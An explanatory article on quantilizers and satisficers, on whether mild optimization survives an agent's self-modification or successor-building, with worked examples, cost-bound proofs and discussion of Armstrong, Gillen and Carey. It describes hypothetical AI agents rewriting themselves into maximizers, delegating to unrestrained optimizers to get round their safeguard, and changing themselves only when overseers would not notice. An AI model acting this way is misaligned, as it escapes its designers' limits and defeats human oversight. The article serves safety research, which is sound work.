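# Quantilizers that build maximizers and the reflective stability of mild optimization

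## What a quantilizer is and what reflective stability means

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an AI agent that picks at random from the better-scoring part of a trusted range of actions, whereas a conventional agent would take the highest-scoring action. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, described the idea in a 2016 AAAI workshop paper. She wanted an agent that does useful work without taking the strange shortcuts that a powerful optimizer may find. The design might not last, because an agent that picks a good action at random might pick one that creates another agent, or a new version of itself, without the same restraint.

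### Why maximizing a flawed score is risky

In decision theory, each outcome has a *utility*, a number that is higher for better outcomes. An action can lead to several outcomes, so its *expected utility* is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities. A trade with a 90% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 10% chance of an outcome worth −20 has an expected utility of 9 − 2 = 7. A *maximizer* is an agent that takes the action with the highest expected utility.

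People have to write the utility function or train a system to learn it, and they can get it wrong. The agent therefore works with a *proxy utility*, U, which may differ from what its designers want. Taylor's example, in the abstract that MIRI's *New paper* reprints, is a maximizer with the task of winning money on the stock market, whose U doesn't account for whether it causes a crash. A weak agent might never find a strategy that profits from crashing the market, but a strong one will find it if it exists, and will choose it even if it scores only slightly above the honest alternatives.

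This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the law's effect depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal, meaning how often very large errors occur. If the tail is long, pushing the measure up can harm the goal. Intuitively, an action can rank at the top because it is very good or because its score is very inflated, and with long-tailed errors the top actions tend to be the ones with inflated scores. A maximizer does little damage if U is nearly right for every available action, but designers of a capable agent will seldom know that it is, because the agent can consider actions they never thought of.

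*Mild optimization* means pursuing a goal well enough without pushing for the extreme. The article *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI that is asked to paint one car pink, does so, and stops. The article distinguishes mildness from low impact. A low-impact agent might still search hard for ways to minimize its side effects, and so find any flaw in how its designers measured them. Mildness concerns how hard the agent searches, whatever its goal. Quantilization is one proposal for achieving mild optimization.

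### How a quantilizer chooses

Besides U, a quantilizer needs a *base distribution*, γ (sometimes written ν), which gives each action a probability. The designers should trust γ enough to accept the risk of drawing an action from it blindly. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them.

A *q-quantilizer*, where q is a fraction between 0 and 1, ranks the actions by expected U and takes them from the top until their total probability under γ is q. It then draws one action from this top group at random, in proportion to γ. Each action in the group therefore has 1/q times its original probability, and all other actions have probability zero.

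Suppose an agent has ten trading plans, and a human trader would pick each of them one time in ten. Plans 1 to 9 have proxy scores of 1 to 9. Plan 10 scores 40 because it profits from a crash it causes. U omits the crash's damage, which is 1,000 on the same scale. With q = 0.2, the quantilizer keeps the top two plans and picks one of them with equal probability.

| | Sampling from γ | 0.2-quantilizer | Maximizer |
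|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each of plans 1–8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of plan 9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Probability of plan 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected proxy utility | 8.5 | 24.5 | 40 |
| Expected damage | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |

The parameter q sets how strongly the agent optimizes. At q = 1 the agent samples from γ, and as q shrinks toward zero it approaches a maximizer over the actions that γ allows. With ten plans, it is already a maximizer at q = 0.1, because the top tenth is plan 10 alone. If the cutoff falls partway through an action's probability, that action gets the remaining probability. At q = 0.25, for example, plans 9 and 10 each have a probability of 0.4 and plan 8 has the remaining 0.2.

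These numbers are unfavorable to the quantilizer because they assume a human trader who crashes the market one time in ten. If γ instead gave the crash plan a probability of one in a million, the 0.2-quantilizer would choose it five times in a million, for an expected damage of 0.005, while the maximizer would still choose it every time.

### The cost bound

Taylor's main guarantee makes this comparison general. Let c(a) be a cost that attaches to action a and that is never negative. The designers do not have to know what c is. The *cost bound* states that a q-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of sampling from γ. Writing Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, the proof needs two lines:

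Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action a, by construction.

Therefore Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

A 0.1-quantilizer can thus cause at most 10 times the expected damage of γ, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. In the table, the 0.2-quantilizer reaches its limit of five times the damage of γ because all the damage comes from a plan it can choose. If all the damage had come from plan 3 instead, the quantilizer would have caused none.

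The second line of the proof requires c to be non-negative. If c were negative for some actions (that is, if they were beneficial), raising their probability would lower the sum, and the inequality could fail. The bound therefore limits harm but does not guarantee that the good γ does is preserved. MIRI notes Taylor's finding that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. For example, if half the actions in γ have an unrecorded side effect worth +1,000 and half have one worth −1,000, the side effects average to zero under γ. Counting only the harmful ones, the expected harm is 500, and five times that is 2,500. No single action can do that much harm, so the bound rules out nothing, and the top fifth by U could consist entirely of harmful actions.

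Among decision rules that meet the bound for every possible cost, a quantilizer achieves the highest expected U. Any such rule must give each action a probability of at most γ(a)/q, because otherwise all the cost could fall on an action that exceeds this limit and break the bound. Within this limit, expected U is highest when the best action gets as much probability as allowed, then the next best, until the probability runs out, which is how a quantilizer assigns it. *Another view of quantilizers* explains the same result in terms of belief, describing quantilizing as the cautious choice for someone who thinks U is accurate on average across γ and assumes the worst about where its errors lie.

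### Building or becoming a strong optimizer

The actions in the trading example are simple, but a capable agent can also do things like write software, hire people or edit its own code. Some of these actions lead to a *strong optimizer*, which is any system, including a modified version of the agent, that pursues a goal without the quantilizer's limit. Let M be the set of actions that result in a strong optimizer. If the agent chooses a *policy* (a complete rule for what to do in every situation) instead of a single action, M is the set of policies that result in a strong optimizer.

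Self-modification is the most obvious route into M. An agent can also leave its own code unchanged and build a *successor*, a separate agent that acts after it. *Other-izing*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, describes a less obvious route, in which even an agent with little power to rewrite itself might create unrestrained components in its own thinking or its surroundings. At many steps in a computation, taking the highest-ranking solution is as easy as taking a random high-ranking one, and a routine that takes the highest-ranking solution is already a small maximizer.

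This makes the edge of M hard to draw. *Mild optimization* mentions the thermostat, which forces part of the world to a particular temperature. Few people would worry about an agent that installs one. But a definition of M that permits every device that steers its surroundings will also permit some that fall just short of a full agent, and one that forbids them all would forbid much ordinary engineering. Membership also depends on an action's results, not on how it looks when the agent takes it. An email to a contractor belongs to M if the contractor's program turns out to be a strong optimizer. The cost bound applies to M as to anything else, so the limit it places on the probability of such actions depends on how probable γ makes them.

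### Three meanings of reflective stability

Writers on this subject use "stable" in several senses, and a design can be stable in one sense but not in another. They also say that an agent "approves" a change to itself, meaning that its decision rule allows it to choose that change.

The weakest requirement is that an agent be *reflectively consistent*, meaning that it can approve building another agent that decides as it does. Some well-known designs fail this requirement. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, give the example of causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they cause, in Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a reliable predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave a small, visible prize alone. Once the box is closed, taking both prizes causes the better result whatever the box contains, so the causal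 agent takes both and finds the box empty. If it could rewrite itself before the prediction, it would become an agent that leaves the small prize alone.

*Reflective stability* is a stronger condition than reflective consistency. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* defines an agent as reflectively stable in some regard if it "will only construct a successor that thinks similarly in that regard". His example is an agent whose utility function counts only paperclips. Under ordinary circumstances, it will build only successors that share this goal, since any other kind would make fewer paperclips. A *satisficer*, an agent that accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a set threshold, is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because it can approve either another satisficer or a maximizer as its successor.

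This definition is hard to apply to a quantilizer, which assigns probabilities to its options instead of approving some and rejecting others. Read strictly, Yudkowsky's "only" would rule out any quantilizer with even one member of M among its top-ranked actions, however improbable that action was. *Mild optimization* makes a comparison instead, saying that a quantilizer is not "just as happy" to rewrite itself into a maximizer. This standard is more workable for an agent that randomizes. It requires that the design keep its way of deciding and not equally approve of replacing it.

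Demski and colleagues study a property closely related to stability, which they call tiling. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time. This matters to them because a safeguard that works at first is of limited use if a highly capable system will later have reason to remove it, by editing itself or manipulating the people in charge. In their theorems, though, an agent meets the standard as long as it does not strictly prefer to modify itself. An agent that is indifferent between keeping a safeguard and dropping it would also meet the standard, and nothing would prevent it from dropping the safeguard.

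An agent that randomizes is suspected of having a reason to rewrite itself, not just of being indifferent to doing so. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* describes, and later disputes, the standard objection that an agent that sometimes takes actions its own utility function ranks below the best has an incentive to rewrite itself so that it stops. In the trading example, a rewrite that always took plan 10 would raise expected U from 24.5 to 40. That looks like a decisive reason to rewrite if the agent judges rewrites by maximizing U, but less clearly so if it chooses rewrites by quantilizing, as it chooses everything else.

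Jeremy Gillen, who has written on soft optimization, uses a narrower definition based on the agent's plans. Suppose an agent's decision process includes a modification, such as randomization, meant to guard against Goodhart's law. Gillen calls the agent reflectively stable if it almost never follows a plan that indirectly avoids that modification, for instance by making an optimizer that does not randomize. An agent can meet this definition even if it replaces most of its reasoning, as long as it keeps the safeguard. It can also fail without changing its own code. If the trading agent draws the plan "write a program that finds the most profitable trade each minute and carries it out", it is still a quantilizer afterwards, but its safeguard no longer governs the trading. Gillen thinks preventing such plans is the hard part, because the default way to accomplish a difficult task involves creating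 new optimization procedures, which by default will lack the original's protections.

### Whether delegation counts as mild

The trading program illustrates a problem that *Mild optimization* treats as central, which is that an agent may find it easy to hand its job to a maximizer. The article compares this to a very intelligent person who grows lazy and builds an AI to do the work because that takes only limited effort. If mildness means only that the first agent makes little effort, then building a maximizer to finish the task counts as mild, and the term no longer rules out the behavior it was meant to exclude. The article proposes counting the optimization done by anything the agent creates toward the agent's own total. Building a second mild agent could then still be acceptable.

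A quantilizer has no such accounting built in, so only γ restrains it. MIRI argues that maximizing can be a very effective way to satisfice without being an effective way to quantilize, and that if delegating to a maximizer is "bizarre" under γ, the quantilizer will avoid it even where the maximizer would score higher on U. The two-line proof supports the weaker claim that delegation is at most 1/q times as likely as it is under γ, which is reassuring only if delegation is very unlikely under γ.

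## Why satisficers have reason to become maximizers

A satisficer's designers tell it how much is enough, and it can stop when it gets there. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that this apparent mildness is fragile, because a satisficer that can rewrite itself can reach its threshold very easily by turning into a maximizer. The argument often shows only that a satisficer may become a maximizer, and showing that it must requires a special kind of case. MIRI holds that quantilizers escape the argument.

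### Armstrong's inequality

Armstrong's example is an agent whose U is the number of paperclips it makes and whose threshold is 9. Once the agent is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and it can stop. A maximizer with the same U would keep making paperclips for as long as it could.

Now let the agent choose what kind of agent will act from this point on. Writing E(U | X) for the expected utility if X is the case, Armstrong's claim is:

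E(U | a maximizer of U acts) ≥ E(U | a satisficer of U acts)

The satisficer and the maximizer have the same abilities and differ only in how they decide. The maximizer's choice always has at least as high an expected U as the satisficer's, because the maximizer chooses the action with the highest expected U.

Armstrong allows one exception: other agents may penalize an agent for being a maximizer. If an AI's operators would shut down any maximizer they found, becoming one could lower expected U. This is a realistic possibility for an AI that people monitor, but the threat of shutdown deters the AI only while it expects them to notice the change.

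Suppose the agent expects 12 paperclips if it stays a satisficer. By the inequality, it would expect at least 12 as a maximizer, so both options clear the threshold of 9. In general, whenever staying a satisficer is good enough, becoming a maximizer is too. The change is therefore acceptable to the agent, but this is weaker than the "want" in Armstrong's title, because the agent has no preference between two acceptable options. A reader asked Armstrong why a satisficer with a high enough expected utility wouldn't be satisfied to remain one. He answered that becoming a maximizer would itself meet the requirement, whereas staying a satisficer might not.

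Armstrong also argues that the change is easy. If reaching its threshold takes a complicated strategy and rewriting itself is simple, the agent can rewrite itself and leave the strategy to the maximizer it becomes. But a satisficer, as defined, doesn't prefer easy actions. Ease matters only if it affects which acceptable option the agent takes, as it could through the order of the agent's search. In *Rationality within Reason*, the philosopher David Schmidtz (1992) describes satisficing in people as a rule for when to stop looking. A satisficer in a cafeteria walks down the line and takes the first adequate meal, while an optimizer keeps looking until the end of the line or until time runs out. An AI that searched like this might well come across a short, all-purpose plan such as "become a maximizer" before any detailed plan for making paperclips. Its designers could arrange the search so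 that this plan came up last, but then the protection would come from the search order, not the threshold.

The argument applies equally to building a separate machine. One of Armstrong's readers thought this was the real problem, because building a maximizing machine to gather resources is often a simple and effective way to satisfice. The machine may keep gathering them after the satisficer has what it needs, and the satisficer then has no particular reason to switch it off.

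A threshold allows wasteful policies as readily as maximizing ones. Arbital gives the example of an agent that approves any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95. If one policy is worth 0.98, the agent can also approve a 97% chance of following it and a 3% chance of following a policy worth nothing, since that mixture is worth 0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 0.951.

### A game show where the satisficer has to change

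If acting like a maximizer is the best way to reach the threshold, a satisficer could presumably do that without rewriting itself. BruceyB, a commenter on Armstrong's post, replied to this suggestion with a case in which the satisficer can't.

Sally is a satisficer with a target of 9 expected paperclips. On a game show, she tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9 paperclips, and if she turns them down she gets 10. Before the toss, Sally considers whether to remain a satisficer. She can predict that if she wins she will accept the 9, because 9 meets her target, so her expectation is

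½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5.

A maximizer would turn down the 9 and take the 10, for an expectation of

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9.

Only the change meets her target, so she rewrites herself.

The example assumes that Sally accepts the first adequate offer. A satisficer could also decline the 9, since 10 is adequate too. But if p is the probability that she accepts the 9, her expectation is 9 − p/2, so she misses her target of 9 unless p is zero.

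Sally therefore has to change, but she doesn't have to become a maximizer, because raising her target to 10 would also make her decline the 9. BruceyB's case shows that a satisficer can have a positive reason to abandon its current decision rule. It also shows that if any change would work, becoming a maximizer would too, barring Armstrong's exception about penalties.

Sally's difficulty comes from judging each choice as it arises. Suppose she chose a whole policy before the toss. The policy of accepting the 9 is worth 8.5 and the policy of declining it is worth 9, so she would choose to decline and stick to that. She would act exactly as a maximizer does, without rewriting herself. Another commenter pointed out that an agent using updateless decision theory already decides this way, because it follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything. Armstrong added to his post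 that such satisficers would behave as maximizers in many situations. He also thought that one with limited computing power might rewrite itself as a precaution, in case it couldn't work out all the right strategies beforehand.

The resemblance is exact here only because 9 is the most anyone can expect from this game. With a target of 8.7, Sally could choose a policy of accepting the 9 up to 60% of the time, since 9 − 0.6/2 = 8.7, which a maximizer would never do. Choosing whole policies thus removes the need to rewrite. It also allows mild behavior if the target is modest, but doesn't require it.

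### Whether a satisficer should have a capped utility

The main objection to this argument is that Armstrong gave his satisficer the wrong utility function. If an agent is truly content with 9 paperclips, a tenth is worth nothing to it, and its utility function should reflect that. One commenter who raised this objection said Armstrong's satisficer was like an honest man modeled as someone who wants to maximize his money and lives under laws he can suspend whenever he likes, which he would soon do. The commenter argued that an agent with contentment built into its utility function would have no wish to become a maximizer.

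Armstrong replied that the critic had described a maximizer with a bounded utility function. The two then agreed on the facts and realized that they were only arguing about the meaning of "satisficer". The critic's satisficer is already a maximizer, whereas an agent that fits Armstrong's definition tends to become one.

The details of the cap affect behavior, however. Suppose that an agent can have 9 paperclips for certain or a one-in-a-million chance of ten million, which is an expected 10. A cap of 9 can apply in two places:

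| | Cap on the expected number | Cap on each outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nine paperclips for certain | 9 | 9 |
| One-in-a-million chance of ten million | 9 | 0.000009 |
| Sally stays a satisficer | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Sally becomes a maximizer of paperclips | 9 | 8.5 |

The critic's formula capped the expected number of paperclips, and under that formula the objection fails in Sally's case. Once she has won the toss, she doesn't care whether she gets 9 or 10, but before the toss she still does better by rewriting herself. The objection works if the cap applies to each outcome, because Sally then gains nothing by changing. An agent that faced the gamble would also have good reason not to become a maximizer of uncapped paperclips, since that maximizer would take the gamble over the certain 9.

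Armstrong's argument does not apply to the agent with capped outcomes, because that agent was never mild. *Mild optimization* considers an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. It prefers a 0.9999 probability of a pink car to a 0.999 probability, so it can gain from further effort as long as any doubt remains. An online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, adds that an AI with a single car to paint could build defenses around it so that nobody could ever repaint it. Both arguments assume that effort uses up nothing the agent cares about. Some of Armstrong's readers proposed subtracting a penalty for effort from the utility, or limiting the agent's time and resources. An agent with such a penalty would stop when the penalty for further effort exceeded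 the value of the added certainty. But the penalty would cover only what the designers had included, so this solution depends on the accurate scoring that mild optimization was supposed to make less necessary.

Schmidtz distinguishes satisficing from moderation. Moderation concerns how much someone wants, while satisficing concerns how they pursue it. A person can optimize in pursuit of something small, or satisfice with the immoderate aim of being a millionaire by thirty. In these terms, the critic's capped agent is a moderate optimizer. Schmidtz also denies that satisficing is just optimizing that accounts for the resources used in searching. That kind of optimizer stops when the expected gain from searching further is worth less than the resources it would take, whereas a satisficer stops because what it has found is good enough, and may have no idea what it would gain by continuing.

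This gives some support to Armstrong's decision to keep the threshold outside the utility function. But Schmidtz appeals to people's other goals to explain why satisficing is rational for them. Someone who settles for a satisfactory house has more time for the rest of life, so satisficing about houses can be part of making life as a whole go as well as possible. Armstrong's agent has no goals besides U, so nothing it cares about gives it a reason to keep the threshold.

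### Consistent but unstable, or not even consistent

In Yudkowsky's terms, satisficers are reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. Armstrong's later verdict was harsher. In *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, a post from 2017, he wrote that satisficers "aren't even reflectively consistent", since in some situations they prefer to become maximizers. The game show supports either verdict, depending on Sally's target:

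| Sally's target | Expectation if she stays a satisficer | Expectation if she becomes a maximizer | What she can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 8.5 | 9 | Either |
| 9 | 8.5 | 9 | Only becoming a maximizer |
| 9.5 | 9 | 9 | Neither |

With a target of 8.5, Sally fits Yudkowsky's description, and with a target of 9, she fits Armstrong's. With a target of 9.5, she would turn down the 9 paperclips of her own accord because they fall short of her target, so she already plays as a maximizer would. She still can't reach her target, and the definition of a satisficer doesn't specify what she should do in that case.

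Yudkowsky and Armstrong also mean different things by consistency. Yudkowsky claims that a satisficer can approve of a satisficing successor, and Arbital cites formal work on tiling that yields satisficers that do. Armstrong requires that a satisficer never be driven to prefer something else. His version is a more useful warning for designers because it shows when the pressure to change arises. A satisficer with an easy target may drift into maximizing because nothing prevents it. If the target is close to the best the satisficer could achieve, it may find that satisficing isn't good enough.

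Maximizers don't have the same reason to change their goals, since a successor with a different goal would serve the current one less well. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three assumptions behind this argument: the agent evaluates future scenarios by its current utility function, it can predict how modifying itself will affect its later behavior, and the utility function doesn't itself endorse modification.

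None of this protects a satisficer's threshold. Sally still counts paperclips after her rewrite, so she keeps her goal and loses only her willingness to settle for 9. Her reason for rewriting herself does depend on the assumption about prediction. If she didn't foresee that she would accept the 9, she might think the game was already worth 9 to her and see no need to change. One commenter objected to BruceyB's example on roughly these grounds. A satisficer can therefore be more stable if it understands itself poorly, but we shouldn't rely on a capable AI having that flaw.

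### Adding an upper limit

A maximizer is acceptable to a satisficer because the satisficer sets only a lower limit on expected utility. Armstrong (2017), in *Agents that don’t become maximisers*, expresses this with a function g, which is 0 when expected utility is below the threshold and 1 otherwise. The satisficer tries to maximize g(E(U)). Since g never falls as expected utility rises, whichever of two policies a U-maximizer prefers scores at least as well on g as the other. This would no longer be true if g fell back to 0 above some upper limit.

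The *doubly bounded satisficer*, which Armstrong describes in *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, has such a limit. It tries to keep the expected value of U between a lower bound L and an upper bound H. (Aspiration-based agents, the subject of *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), also keep expected totals within a set range.) Suppose L is 4 and H is 6. If a U-maximizer would achieve 10, the agent refuses to become one because 10 is above H. It would accept if a maximizer could achieve at most 5.5.

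An agent that is satisfied when U falls between L and H may still become a maximizer of something else. Let U′ be 1 if U is in that range and 0 otherwise. When the agent knows exactly what each policy will lead to, any policy that satisfies it also maximizes U′, so it can simply become a U′-maximizer. Under uncertainty, that U′-maximizer would behave like the AI with the pink car, and could put any amount of effort into making it slightly more certain that U stayed in range.

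Under uncertainty, though, the doubly bounded agent and the U′-maximizer can come apart. Armstrong considers an agent that will see two numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and will then pick one of them as the value of U. Picking at random is worth 1/2 on average. Always picking the larger is worth 2/3, which is the best possible. What the agent does depends on where its narrow target range lies:

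- If the range surrounds 2/3, the agent has to behave almost exactly like a U-maximizer.
- If the range surrounds 1/2, it can pick at random. It can also maximize U′, provided that it breaks ties at random. Most pairs are ties, because both numbers usually fall outside the range, and a U′-maximizer that broke ties in favor of the larger number would average about 2/3 and miss.
- For a range in between, it can pick the larger number when both exceed 1/2 and otherwise pick at random. Armstrong says that no natural utility function corresponds to this policy. He puts its value at 19/48, but that can't be right, because the policy never does worse than picking at random. The correct value is ¼ × 5/6 + ½ × 1/2 + ¼ × 1/4 = 25/48.

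*Agents that don't become maximisers* has a stranger example. Three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants an expected utility strictly between 4 and 6. One action will be removed at random, and the agent will choose between the other two. It could plan to choose 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, for an average of 5. These choices go in a circle, so no utility function could produce them as strict preferences. Every plan that ranks the three actions in a consistent order gives an average outside the range. The agent can avoid the circle by taking the 5 whenever it is available and choosing at random between 0 and 10, so it doesn't need to rewrite itself here. But if the actions are worth 0, 4 and 11, it may be left with 0 and 4, neither of which is in range. Like Sally, it then has a reason to commit itself before the removal.

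The upper limit has a more practical weakness, which Armstrong acknowledges. It applies to an average, so an agent can meet it by mixing an extreme plan with a useless one. With limits of 4 and 6, the agent can't approve of becoming a U-maximizer that would achieve 100, but it can approve of a lottery with a 5% chance of becoming that maximizer and a 95% chance of achieving nothing, because the lottery averages 5.

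## What the cost bound says about building a maximizer

An agent with an upper limit on its expected utility can still gamble on becoming a maximizer, because the limit applies only to an average. A quantilizer is less free to gamble, because it can't choose any policy with more than 1/q times the policy's probability under γ. MIRI used this bound in 2015 to argue that a quantilizer, unlike a satisficer, will avoid delegating to a maximizer if delegation is bizarre under γ. It expected the same reasoning to discourage other strange strategies, such as lowering cancer rates by making another terminal illness more common.

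Yudkowsky similarly argues in *Mild optimization* that a quantilizer avoids narrowing the future too much, even toward outcomes with very high utility, and that a powerful optimizer would narrow it a great deal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, says, however, that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its quantilizing algorithm when it improves itself or builds new agents.

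These views conflict less than they seem to. If building a quantilizer and building a maximizer have the same probability under γ, and both rank in the top q, the agent is equally likely to do either, so any bias against building a maximizer comes from γ.

### The probability of building a strong optimizer

MIRI didn't specify how improbable a bizarre policy has to be, but the cost bound gives an answer. Assign a cost of 1 to every policy in M, the set of policies that result in a strong optimizer, and a cost of 0 to every other policy. The expected cost is then the probability of drawing a member of M, so

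Q(M) ≤ γ(M)/q.

The two sides are equal if all of M ranks in the top q, because each member then has exactly 1/q times its original probability. Members of M that rank below the cutoff get probability zero, which makes Q(M) smaller.

Designers should plan for the bound to hold with equality. By Armstrong's inequality, a maximizer of U does at least as well on U as an equally able agent that decides in any other way, so policies that competently hand the job to such a maximizer will tend to rank near the top. M also contains botched optimizers and optimizers with unrelated goals, which may rank low, but they aren't the reason delegation is tempting.

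*Embedded Agency* compares γ to a large heap of apples with a single rotten one, from which a random pick is very likely safe. Suppose that the heap holds a million apples and that q = 0.01, so the agent picks at random from the 10,000 that rank highest:

- If one apple is rotten and it ranks near the top, the agent picks it with a probability of 1 in 10,000. This is the case of γ(M) = 0.000001.
- If 20,000 apples are rotten and they outrank all the others, every apple in the top 10,000 is rotten. This is the case of γ(M) = 0.02. The agent builds a strong optimizer with certainty, although a blind draw from γ would do so only once in fifty times.

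In the second case, people follow the policy once in fifty times, so γ(M)/q is 2 for a 0.01-quantilizer. This bound rules out nothing, because a probability never exceeds 1. The inequality is informative only if γ(M) is smaller than q, which here means that people follow the policy less than once in a hundred times.

A designer who adjusted q by watching the agent's score might not notice the problem. With γ(M) = 0.02 and M ranked highest, the chance of building a strong optimizer rises from 4% at q = 0.5 to 20% at q = 0.1 and 100% at q = 0.02, while expected U never falls. *Embedded Agency* warns that quantilization gives designers a parameter that seems to improve performance while it raises the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. It suggests setting q by dividing the expected error under γ by the risk that the designers will accept. For M, a team that accepts a 1-in-1,000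 chance of a strong optimizer could set q as low as 0.001 if γ(M) were 0.000001. If γ(M) were 0.02, the formula would give q = 20, but q cannot exceed 1, and even sampling directly from γ would build strong optimizers twenty times as often as the team accepts.

Ties can lower the probability. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a formula for quantilizers in which options tied at the cutoff share the remaining probability in proportion to γ. Suppose U is 1 for success and 0 for failure, 5% of the policies in γ are certain to succeed, and the 2% in M are among them. All the successful policies tie, so the agent builds a strong optimizer with probability 0.02/0.05 = 40%, instead of with certainty. But a small difference in the chance of success breaks the tie. If the policies in M succeed with probability 0.9999 and the other 3% with probability 0.999,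 those in M rank first again and the probability returns to 100%.

### A limit on harm, not on construction

The cost of a policy can include everything that follows from it, even what a successor does long after the first agent has stopped acting, so the cost bound covers the harm that successors cause. But a quantilizer can build a strong optimizer every time and still satisfy the bound, as long as the strong optimizers that come up under γ do little harm. For example, engineers often write software that searches for the shortest delivery routes without a quantilizer's limit on optimization, and usually nothing bad happens.

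Take the scale on which a market crash costs 1,000, and suppose the designers know that the expected harm of sampling from γ is at most 0.1. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the two cases then look like this:

| | γ(M) = 0.000001 | γ(M) = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of building a strong optimizer | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Highest possible average harm of a policy in M | 100,000 | 5 |
| Highest possible expected harm through strong optimizers | 10 | 10 |

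The middle row is 0.1, the expected harm under γ, divided by γ(M), because the policies in M can account for at most all of that harm. In the second case the agent's expected harm can reach 10, twice the average for M, because the harmful half of M may rank above the harmless half.

Both agents satisfy the cost bound. The first will probably never build a strong optimizer, but if it does, the result could be as bad as a hundred market crashes. The second always builds one, with mild results on average. Only the first keeps its way of making decisions, so a quantilizer can satisfy the bound without being reflectively stable.

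The same reasoning works without putting a number on harm. If an event has probability ε when the agent samples from γ, it has probability at most ε/q when the agent quantilizes. The event can be something a successor does, such as crashing a market ten years later. But the bound depends on probabilities at the time of the draw. Once the successor is running, its decisions don't involve γ, and the bound doesn't correct for mistakes the designers made about how it would behave.

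### Gillen's argument from a single choice

Gillen argues that a quantilizer must be reflectively stable if it chooses one policy at the start and then follows it, and if its proxy U is accurate enough. He assumes that the average gap between U and the true utility V, weighted by γ, is at most a small ε. A policy that scores well on U but builds an optimizer with bad results has a large gap between U and V. Such policies must be very improbable under γ, or the average would exceed ε.

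Let B be the set of policies that build an optimizer and have a gap of at least D. They contribute at least D × γ(B) to the average, so

γ(B) ≤ ε/D, and therefore Q(B) ≤ ε/(qD).

With ε = 0.001, D = 100 and q = 0.01, γ(B) is at most 1 in 100,000, and the quantilizer picks a member of B with probability at most 1 in 1,000.

The argument is valid, and it isn't trivial, because the same premise would not protect a maximizer. A maximizer would choose a member of B with certainty if that policy scored highest, however improbable it was under γ. But the premise already implies that sampling from γ seldom produces a harmful optimizer. The argument shows that quantilizing raises this probability by at most a factor of 1/q, and doesn't explain why the probability is low under γ.

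Gillen agrees. He made the argument to criticize an account of reflective stability that took such a premise for granted, and he said that the premise hides most of the difficulty. When a reader asked whether quantilizers were therefore stable in general, even if γ always led them to rewrite themselves, he answered that assuming the premise seems wrong. The premise is also hard to test because, as Gillen pointed out, estimating how well a supposedly safe agent performs would require running it many times, which would sample its most dangerous behavior.

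The conclusion is also weaker than reflective stability as Gillen defines it, which requires that the agent almost never follow a plan that avoids its safeguard. Gillen's premise makes harmful optimizers rare but places almost no limit on harmless ones. Suppose that γ(M) = 0.02, that the policies in M rank highest, and that each has a gap of only 0.01. These policies add 0.0002 to the average, so the premise with ε = 0.001 can easily be true, but a 0.01-quantilizer will hand its work to an unrestrained optimizer every time.

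### Conditions for the guarantee

For the cost bound to protect people from what a quantilizer's successors do, five conditions have to hold:

- The agent chooses a whole policy once. If it draws again at every step, the factor of 1/q can multiply with each draw.
- The effects that U leaves out are never beneficial, so that costs are never negative.
- Sampling from γ has a low expected cost, counting long-run effects.
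- A policy does no more harm when the machine carries it out than it did in the cases from which the designers judged γ.
- The search for good policies doesn't itself create a strong optimizer.

### When hidden effects can be good

Ordinary actions often have good side effects that nobody wrote into U. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) worked out how these side effects affect the guarantee. He divides a policy's true performance into the score U and a hidden part, I, which is negative for harm and positive for benefit. In his setting γ comes from human demonstrations, and he assumes that I averages at least −k across them. The idea is that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but will still demonstrate it.

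If I is never positive, the ordinary cost bound applies, and the quantilizer's expected hidden loss is at most k/q. Now suppose that I can be as high as b. Treat b − I as the cost. It is never negative, and its average under γ is at most b + k, so its average for the quantilizer is at most (b + k)/q. Subtracting b gives a maximum expected hidden loss of

k/q + b(1 − q)/q.

With q = 0.01 and k = 1, the guarantee weakens quickly as b grows:

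| Largest possible hidden benefit (b) | Largest expected hidden loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 199 |
| 10 | 1,090 |
| 1,000 | 99,100 |

Hidden benefits can cancel hidden harms when the designers judge γ by its average. Suppose that 98% of the policies in γ have a hidden benefit of 10, and the other 2% build a strong optimizer with a hidden harm of 490. The average is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 490 = 0, so the demonstrations look harmless overall. But if the policies that build strong optimizers rank highest, a 0.01-quantilizer always picks one of them and causes a hidden harm of 490.

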